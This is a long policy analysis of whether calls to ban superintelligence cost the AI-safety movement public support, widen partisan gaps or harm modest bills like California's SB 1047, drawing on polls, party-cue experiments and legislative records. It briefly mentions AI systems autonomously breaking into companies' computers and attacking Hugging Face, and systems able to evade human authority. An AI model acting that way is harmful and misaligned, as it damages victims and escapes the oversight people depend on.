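In a study of radical factions by Simpson and colleagues, an animal rights group lost a lot of support when it demanded an end to meat-eating. Most participants presumably ate meat, so the demand threatened something they enjoyed every day. A ban on superintelligence would not take away anything people now have, and only 16% of Americans clearly favored building superhuman AI under current conditions. If people turn against a group mainly because they dislike its demand, calling for a superintelligence ban should alienate far fewer of them. Calling for a halt to all frontier development is riskier, because a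 halt would also delay the next version of tools that many voters use.

Opinion trends show no sign of a general backlash either. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the share was close to the 53% that Quinnipiac found in September. In between, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement, and Sanders and Casar announced their proposal shortly before the September poll. The rise may be due more to events than to any campaign, and people can become more afraid of AI while thinking less of those who warn about it. But if calls for a ban had made worrying about AI seem ridiculous, fewer people would probably have admitted to it.

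Claim (c) therefore looks doubtful in its broad form. Most Americans accept a conditional ban on superintelligence when a pollster describes one, so asking for it is unlikely to shock them. A narrower version is still plausible. Only 20% to 30% choose to stop powerful AI when they can also choose slower development or strict rules, and the rest might come to see a group that insists on stopping as unreasonable.

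## Whether the issue has split along party lines

Overall support for restraining AI can hold steady while the gap between Democrats and Republicans widens. A wider gap would hurt modest measures. A testing bill that most voters in both parties like can attract sponsors from both, but if only Democrats like it, its chances depend on which party controls Congress.

### How voters take cues from their party

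Few voters study AI bills, so many judge a proposal by which politicians support it, a hint that political scientists call a party cue. *Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, describes how powerful these cues can be. Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong opinions about welfare, an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. For some, the plan was more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. For others, it was unusually harsh, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Each report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

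Liberals rated their support for the plan at 5.46 out of 7 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated theirs at 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's support. The students didn't notice how much party backing had influenced them. They said the plan's details had influenced them a great deal (5.71 out of 7) and the views of typical Democrats or Republicans much less (3.25).

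Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and told them that each party was nearly unanimous, so party cues probably affect ordinary voters less. He expected cues to matter most when a policy is ambiguous, as a ban on superintelligence is for most people. Campaigners may be able to reduce their influence by explaining exactly what a ban would cover. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder did not measurably reduce that reliance.

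Cohen also found, though he had not predicted it, that students of both ideologies liked a plan more when it was backed by the party less expected to support it. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. Sanders has attacked large corporations for decades, so it is no surprise that he wants to stop AI companies. The same demand from a conservative Republican might persuade more people in both parties.

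### Party gaps from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The public argument over a pause, which began in 2023, therefore did not leave the parties further apart on this question.

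On other questions, a gap has opened, with Democrats warier than Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026 on whether people trust the government to regulate AI and companies to develop it responsibly. In December 2025 and again in October 2026, a month after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Navigator, a polling project run by progressives, asked voters whether they wanted more regulation of AI. The results are in Russell, Smith and Cousens's *Views of AI and data centers* (2025) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

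| View | Earlier poll | Later poll | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | June 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | from -13 to +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024: Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% | February 2026: Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% | from -16 to +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024: Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% | February 2026: Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% | from -1 to +12 |
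| Want more regulation of AI | December 2025: Democrats 63%, Republicans 59% | October 2026: Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% | from +4 to +13 |

Only the last row covers the period when the ban became a progressive bill. The gap between the parties widened by nine points, but support for regulation rose in both, and most Republicans still wanted more of it. If each poll included about 400 people from each party, the 95% confidence interval for the widening runs from roughly 0 to 18 points. Navigator also recruits from an online panel that people choose to join, which adds uncertainty not included in this interval.

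On the same assumption, Republican support for regulation is unlikely to have fallen by more than about five points, which is evidence that the bill didn't drive large numbers of Republicans away from regulation. The bill could still have had a subtler effect. Democrats and Republicans both saw AI systems break into companies' computers in the summer of 2026, but support rose by 11 points among Democrats and only 2 among Republicans, so something may have held Republicans back.

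The gap in trust in AI companies had appeared by February, so the bill can't explain it. The Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations shows a similar change. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats' views had since become far more negative.

Democrats and Republicans differ most about the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll that began the day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, Labow reports. A single poll can't show whether that 22-point gap was new.

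Modest measures have kept broad support in both parties. In August 2025, before the Statement on Superintelligence, majorities of both parties favored five regulatory proposals then before Congress (University of Maryland, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). In a June poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails (Cawley, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026). In July, Baeza Garcia reported strong bipartisan support for a federal AI agency, which later became part of the Sanders-Casar plan (*Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*,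 2026).

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In December 2025, 23% of voters trusted Democrats more on the issue and 25% trusted Republicans more. The AP-NORC poll put the figures at 23% and 21%, respectively. In September 2026, two polls published a week apart had different parties ahead. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that only about half of the people who identify with a party told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better.

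This may change as politicians compete over AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who named AI among the five issues Washington should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, and that Democrats are making anxiety about AI a theme of the 2028 presidential race. If they succeed, voters will soon receive many Democratic cues about AI that are unrelated to a ban.

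### Who signs and who sponsors

The demand for a ban began with support from both the right and the left. Signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. None of the three held office, so none had to defend the signature to voters. Bannon's and Beck's signatures show that some conservatives want a ban, but not how many conservative voters do.

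In Congress, both lead sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are on the left, and Sanders also introduced the bill to stop data center construction.

The modest bills have more bipartisan support. The Stop Rogue AI Act has a sponsor from each party, and Hawley, a Republican, proposed his testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Hawley's bill goes well beyond voluntary guidelines, so a Republican can support serious federal oversight of AI without joining Sanders.

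These few bills fit the theory that bans attract support from one party and modest measures attract support from both, but they can't establish it. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bills above are the prominent ones, and the modest bills among them may have become prominent partly because they are bipartisan.

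### The demand, the sponsor or the president

A party gap could come from the demand itself, from the politician making it, or from Trump, who opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

The demand could divide the parties even without Sanders's involvement, because the United States might lose its lead if it halted development. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider competing with China and growing the economy highly important goals for AI policy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

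If calling for a ban were enough to polarize opinion about regulation, though, earlier campaigns for a pause or a ban should have done so too. Two months after the 2025 Statement, Democrats and Republicans were only four points apart on whether they wanted more regulation. This is evidence against a large effect on support for modest measures, but it is little evidence about opinion on a ban, which may have divided the parties even then.

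Sanders may have widened the gap by turning the ban into something Democrats support and Republicans oppose. Navigator's polls are consistent with that, but much else happened in the ten months between them. The finding that 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders-Casar plan doesn't settle the question either, because that total could come from broad support in both parties or near-unanimous support in one.

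Trump's influence best fits the timing of the earlier changes. After he replaced Joe Biden, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats became less confident. People usually trust a government more when their own party runs it, so this reversal probably reflects feelings about Trump more than feelings about AI. Confidence in AI companies is a better test of views on AI, and Republicans and Democrats also diverged on that, but the companies had changed over the same two years.

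One poll suggests that much of the disagreement concerns Trump personally. *Trump and AI* surveyed 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026, after the ban proposal had become public. Asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. But only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans. Many Republicans were not simply following him, however. Although 77% approved of his overall performance, 42% were unsure about his AI policy, and only 28% thought he put safety first.

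An experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of five proposals:

- an audit law with no named sponsor
- a superintelligence ban with no named sponsor
- the same ban, proposed by Sanders
- the same ban, with Bannon's support
- the same ban with no named sponsor, plus a sentence saying that Trump opposes slowing AI down

If the demand for a ban divides people by party, the party gap should be wider for the unsponsored ban than for the audit law. If Sanders divides them, naming him as the sponsor should widen the gap, and naming Bannon instead should narrow it. If Trump divides them, including the sentence about him should widen the gap. Everyone would then say whether they support mandatory incident reporting. A wider party gap on that question among people who had read about Sanders' ban would show that his sponsorship also damages modest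 measures.

The experiment would need about 780 Democrats and 780 Republicans for each version, or some 7,800 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap. That is about as many people as in the French study of climate protest. The main weakness is that many Americans already know where Sanders and Trump stand and may think of the missing name anyway. Repeating the experiment in Britain would help, because lawmakers there also have a ban bill but neither man leads a party.

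The timing of polls could also help narrow down the cause. If Navigator or another pollster asked the same question about regulation in August 2026 and again in late September, the party breakdowns would show whether the gap widened before or after Sanders and Casar announced their plan on September 3. If the gap was already 13 points in August, the bill did not cause it.

Congress publishes the date on which each member cosponsors a bill, so researchers could check whether Republicans stopped joining audit and testing bills after September 3. They could also watch whether Republicans cosponsor Casar's narrower proposal against AI that improves itself. If Republicans did, the original bill's breadth would look like a bigger obstacle than its sponsor.

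## How lawmakers and officials respond to calls for prohibition

The sharpest official refusals came in September 2026, when AI companies were also asking for restraint. Eight days after Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Officials therefore received a strong request and a mild one at almost the same time.

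### Washington in September 2026

Trump responded on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he said "we can put guardrails" but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that whoever wins with AI wins. Basu (2026) points out in *Washington's AI paralysis* that it was unclear whom he meant by "negative forces", since the heads of America's leading labs were now among those calling for a slowdown.

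David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told OpenAI and Anthropic that if they really think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without getting Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Many of Trump's allies in venture capital suspect that the big companies warn about AI to secure favorable regulations.

House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would bring members back to vote on AI regulation if a solution existed, but he thought Congress did not know enough to write rules quickly. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet first.

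Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but had no common position on what to do. Sanders and Casar wanted a ban, Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads House Democrats, called a meeting to discuss the options.

The ban proposal did not deter every Republican from addressing the subject, and some moved toward restraint. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack by one of its models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working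 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

The demand for a ban can't by itself explain why Trump, Sacks and Johnson resisted, because they turned down the executives' milder request too. Trump had also favored faster development and lighter regulation since returning to office in January 2025, well before Sanders took up the call for a ban.

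This comparison has weaknesses. The ban had been in the news for more than a week when the executives spoke, so officials may have heard every call for restraint as part of one campaign. The executives also had a commercial interest, which Sacks used against them. Officials might have responded better to an academic asking for the same slowdown.

### Objections to a ban and objections to any rules

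Only some of the officials' objections are relevant to whether asking for a ban loses the movement more credibility and influence than asking for audits. Fears of losing to China or losing economic growth apply to almost any rule that slows development, as does the suspicion that companies want regulation for their own benefit. Doubts about definitions and enforcement apply much more strongly to a ban. An auditor can inspect a company's model without deciding whether it counts as superintelligent, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban would have to prove that it does. Reason raised this kind of objection when it complained that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw existing models.

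Members of Britain's House of Lords disagreed about an international moratorium on superintelligence when Philip Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government about one on January 29, 2026. Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes the official record of the speeches. Paul Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium "our only hope", however hard it would be to agree on and enforce. Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Trump would probably obstruct it. Lionel Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, had talked to colleagues at two British AI institutes and concluded that it would be unenforceable. Wilf Stevenson, a Labour peer, wanted the government to confirm that it had no plan to suppress the technology.

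Two of the doubters then asked for modest measures. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report on their AI and submit to audits. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on a law forcing companies to open their models to safety testing. Neither treated testing or auditing as a step toward a moratorium, although claim (e) suggests they would. The debate about a moratorium gave them an occasion to ask for less, though they might have made the same proposals in any debate on AI.

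Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and using AI "will keep us safest of all" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026) described this as a way of dismissing the moratorium. Five days later another minister, Lord Leong, promised to legislate only where necessary and "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

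### ControlAI and the British bill

Hunt thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, for supporting him in that debate. ControlAI knew no British politicians when it began contacting them in late 2024. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Commons signatories made up about 7% of that chamber.

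ControlAI's statement warned of extinction and said that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but its demand was fairly mild. Signatories endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, not a ban. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when ControlAI showed a draft to several members of Parliament (MPs) and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026. People who work in politics can evidently overestimate how much an alarming message will deter politicians from signing.

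lgonza compares the campaign with Zero Hour, a climate group that took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians for a bill. ControlAI recruited about 94 a year to Zero Hour's 45, with roughly three people working on Parliament. But backing a particular bill commits a politician to more than signing a general statement does. lgonza and a coauthor also belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

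ControlAI then went further with its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on September 8, 2026. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that it covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace, evade or disable human authorities. Violators could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. The bill's definition avoids the Sanders-Casar problem of comparing machines with people task by task, but regulators would still have to judge whether a system could escape human authority before it had done so.

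More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on September 11 in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If most of them had also signed the earlier statement, about three quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to move from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The true share could be lower, because AI incidents over the summer probably brought in new supporters.

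The government said the bill was not the right approach, which makes it unlikely to pass. Private members' bills, which individual lawmakers introduce without government backing, rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that lawmakers often use them to raise awareness of an issue.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, rejected the bill because he said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centers to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law. A company that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit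 from the owners, but that is not a prohibition on training. Still, Narayan's willingness to say Britain already has a ban suggests that he doesn't consider the idea disreputable.

On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that he was drawing a line in the sand. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarizes his position as a demand that humans always retain control over AI. He proposed four principles:

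- people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong
- developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts, possibly working inside the labs, must check how developers manage those risks
- developers and governments should aim to maximize AI's benefits while limiting its dangers

These are guardrails rather than a ban, but they go well beyond Lloyd's reply in January. The ban campaign did not prevent the government from moving toward modest measures, and it may have helped. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) points to other causes. Burnham cited conversations with the labs, a letter from the government's AI Security Institute warning that AI could outrun human oversight, and a jump in AI-assisted cyberattacks, with more reported in November than in the previous six months combined. He was also a new prime minister,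 free to depart from his predecessor's position.

Sobel's standing offers a small test of claim (a), that asking for a ban lowers lawmakers' trust. He chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, and six days after he introduced the ban, the committee called for a broad AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). His colleagues had probably agreed on the report before September 8, so it is little evidence of how they reacted to the bill, but it does show that one politician can ask for a ban and broader regulation at the same time.

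### What lawmakers tell the campaigners

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British politicians, has written the fullest account of their private reactions. In her 2025 article, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80% to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, few of whom had time to study AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

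Some politicians suspected that technology executives talk about extinction to attract investment. García Martínez answered by pointing to scientists with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. She thought she lacked the authority to make the claim herself, so she would show politicians a list of the scientists and executives who had signed the 2023 extinction warning. Her credibility came largely from these signatories, so it is important for campaigners that scientists are willing to support such warnings publicly.

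García Martínez had expected reactions to differ by party but found that a politician's background mattered more. By May 2025, one in three of the politicians she had met had signed the statement. A year later, lgonza put the success rate at about 48.5% over more than 160 meetings. If both figures were calculated the same way, roughly 60% of the meetings after May 2025 succeeded. Over the same period, ControlAI had begun to argue more directly for a prohibition, so being more open about that goal didn't visibly deter politicians. But García Martínez also had more signatories to point to, and AI's harms had become more obvious.

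These accounts can easily miss a loss of trust. Politicians who think ControlAI is absurd may refuse to meet it, and García Martínez says those who do meet her are usually too polite to call the briefing stupid. A fairer test would be to send meeting requests to about 600 state legislators, with half of the requests, chosen at random, mentioning a ban and the rest mentioning audits. Researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptances from 30% to 20%.

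### Why officials resist what many voters accept

Most Americans tell pollsters they favor a conditional ban, while most officials oppose one. This gap could exist because the issue matters little to voters, and politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect votes. PauseAI ran into this problem at a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with the group but said she could not act without public support.

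There is modest evidence that letters from constituents help. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with directly winning about five to ten signatures. García Martínez thinks the emails also made other politicians readier to engage. In the United States, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages urging officials to support a prohibition. If all had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 360 on average, yet few members have endorsed a ban. Messages sent through a campaign's website probably count for less than the personal letters that *Explaining the Joke* discusses.

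Lobbying could explain part of the British record. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament and did well with them, but the ministers whom companies were meeting rejected a ban. But ministers who want economic growth would seek out technology companies anyway, so the meetings may be as much a result of their views as a cause. Lobbying by the leading labs also doesn't explain the events of September 2026 in Washington well, because Trump and Johnson rejected what the heads of those labs were asking for.

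A lack of expertise also can't explain much of the gap, because voters know even less about AI than politicians do and are more willing to ban it. Politicians who don't understand AI may instead delay, as when Johnson warned against rules that Congress doesn't understand. Briefings seem to persuade many politicians that the danger is real, but Tarassenko, who knew the subject well, still thought a moratorium would fail.

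Unlike poll respondents, officials are also responsible for national security. This fits Trump's talk of beating China and Lloyd's claim that leadership in AI would keep Britain safe. But security can also be a reason for restraint. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that, at a House hearing on competition with China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI "should be released until we know it's safe". Sobel likewise presented superintelligence as a threat to British sovereignty.

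Holding office may matter more than any of these. An ordinary MP can sign a letter with few consequences, but a minister who backs a ban has to enforce it, defend its economic effects and negotiate with Washington. Serving British ministers also have to support government policy in public or resign. The 15 former ministers who wrote to Burnham had government experience but no longer faced those constraints.

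## How opponents use ban advocacy against modest bills

Claim (e), that asking for a ban makes modest measures harder to pass, is most plausible if opponents can persuade undecided lawmakers that a testing bill comes from people who want to shut AI down. California's SB 1047 is a good case to check because the bill was fairly mild, some of its supporters had publicly asked for a pause, and its opponents explained their objections at length in 2024.

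### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed the bill at companies developing the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), these companies would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

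The bill did not include a pause. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

Two of those four professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Elon Musk, who also endorsed SB 1047, had signed it too. KQED reports that PauseAI, which had organized protests at the offices of Meta and OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. Opponents could therefore have truthfully linked the bill to demands for a pause.

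### What opponents said

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most public campaign against the bill. Its partner Anjney Midha argued against it on June 19, 2024, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). By then the bill covered only models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, but Midha thought cheaper computing would soon make it apply to startups too. He dismissed the dangers as "largely science fiction" and compared them to Skynet, the killer AI in the *Terminator* films.

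In an August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that the bill was vague and unconstitutional, would burden startups, and would expose executives to perjury charges over their safety certifications. The firm also thought the bill would favor companies that keep their models private over those that release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Neither Midha nor the firm's letter mentioned the 2023 pause letter, PauseAI or support for a ban. Midha did ridicule the idea of catastrophe, so warnings about extinction gave him something to attack. Apparently he either found nothing to attack in calls for a pause or saw no need to use them.

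The policy writer Dean Ball came much closer to using the tactic that moderates fear. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, written shortly before the Assembly voted, he described the bill's supporters as "doomers" with a history of extreme proposals. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047, had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. Ball counted this among proposals for "de facto bans" on open-source models larger than GPT-3. He also cited a proposal from Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, to create an international consortium and make all advanced AI development outside it illegal.

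Ball's argument only partly supports claim (e). His use of Conjecture's plan shows that one group's call for prohibition can be used against another group's bill. But his main example was an earlier proposal by the bill's own co-sponsor, which he could have cited even if no separate group had campaigned for a ban. He also called Max Tegmark, whose institute organized the pause letter, a doomer, but did not mention the letter.

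Other opponents argued that SB 1047 would itself become a ban over time. In a coalition letter published by R Street, a free-market think tank, they conceded that it "would not ban any existing open-source model" but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. This argument depends on how fast models grow and doesn't rely on PauseAI's advocacy. The a16z letter cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was increasing 4.1-fold a year, which would multiply it by ten in about 20 months. A fixed threshold would then cover more models every year.

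### The "doomer" label

Fortune (2024) described doomers as pessimists "pushing for guardrails" against AI's alleged threat to humanity. By that definition, someone who fears extinction but asks only for audits is a doomer. The newsletter From the New World used the word that way when it blamed SB 1047 on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. The insult targeted their beliefs about human extinction, so it would have fit them even if nobody had proposed a ban.

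The label "doomer" makes it easy to lump people together, because it covers both a researcher drafting an incident-reporting rule and a protester demanding a permanent halt. Ball wrote that when ChatGPT appeared, doomers led almost all the groups working on AI policy, including the Center for the Governance of AI, a research organization. But people who are not hostile to regulation use the word too. Gary Marcus uses it to criticize forecasts he finds overconfident, and Scott Alexander applies it to his own side.

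Some officials made a similar complaint more politely. House Science Committee Democrats, quoted in From the New World's *Need to Know*, said SB 1047 was "skewed towards addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable harms. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

Supporters tried to keep the bill separate from predictions of doom. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support it without believing that an "AI-terminator" would wake up and kill everyone. He pointed instead to hackers disabling infrastructure and to biological weapons. The bill still drew jokes about the *Terminator* films, and supporters could hardly hide that many of them did fear extinction.

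### Newsom's veto

Despite these attacks, SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, winning about three quarters of the votes cast in each. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He feared the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

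He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major disaster before acting, and said he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". He did not ridicule the idea of catastrophe, and he did not mention a pause, a ban or the people behind the bill.

Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, suspects that he was repaying wealthy allies. One was the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This is plausible but unproven, and it comes from the losing side. Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, also thought the stated reasons might be mostly convenient ones, though he suspected that criticism of the computing threshold had influenced the message. If Newsom privately worried about being associated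 with doomers, his message shows no sign of it.

### Taint or no protection

One interpretation of SB 1047's defeat is that the bill was hurt by its association with ban advocates and their allies. Ball's article is the best evidence for this, because he judged the bill partly by what its backers had proposed elsewhere. The fight also made it easier to attack the same backers again. Leicht wrote that opponents had cast many safety leaders as "bogeymen" and would now be ready to resist the next bill from the start. But he blamed this on the fight over SB 1047 itself, which he thought would have been divisive even if Newsom had signed the bill.

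The opposite reading is that moderation did not protect the bill. Its drafters exempted cheaper models and took Anthropic's feedback into account, but OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that developers would never be liable for what other people did with their models, so almost no version of SB 1047 could have satisfied him. Leicht added that because supporters had presented the bill as minimal, politicians elsewhere could conclude from its failure that the case for AI safety laws must be weak.

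This table lists bills that had little to do with extinction or a ban, for a rough comparison. All but the last are from California's 2024 session.

| Bill | What it required | Attacked as the work of doomers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety plans for the largest models | Yes | Legislature passed it, Newsom vetoed it |
| AB 2930 | Checks for discrimination by AI | None reported | A committee narrowed it, and its author withdrew it |
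| AB 3211 | Labels on AI-generated content | None reported | The Senate did not take it up |
| SB 942 | Free tools for detecting AI-generated content | None reported | Legislature passed it |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Checks for discrimination by AI | None reported | The governor signed it, with reservations |

The anti-discrimination bill, AB 2930, drew broader opposition than SB 1047 did. KQED reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both, but nearly 100 other companies also opposed AB 2930, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drugmaker Pfizer. The bill would have affected firms that merely use AI for decisions about housing, insurance or health care, which seems to explain the size of the opposition better than anyone's reputation does. The labeling bill failed even though OpenAI and Microsoft supported it.

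Opponents can also exploit other associations. Ball linked AB 2930, AB 3211 and SB 1047 to regulators in Brussels, whose officials had advised California's lawmakers. A sponsor with no ties to doomers could therefore still be accused of importing European bureaucracy.

Some opponents seem to regard almost any AI rule as extreme. R Street, under a headline about "AI regulatory extremism", praised the veto for rejecting a "sweeping war on computation", then said that Colorado's law raised "many of the same concerns". An American Spectator columnist wrote in *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now* that more than 1,000 AI bills before lawmakers would do little except threaten American competitiveness. Opponents with such broad objections are unlikely to support a bill because its sponsors have disowned PauseAI.

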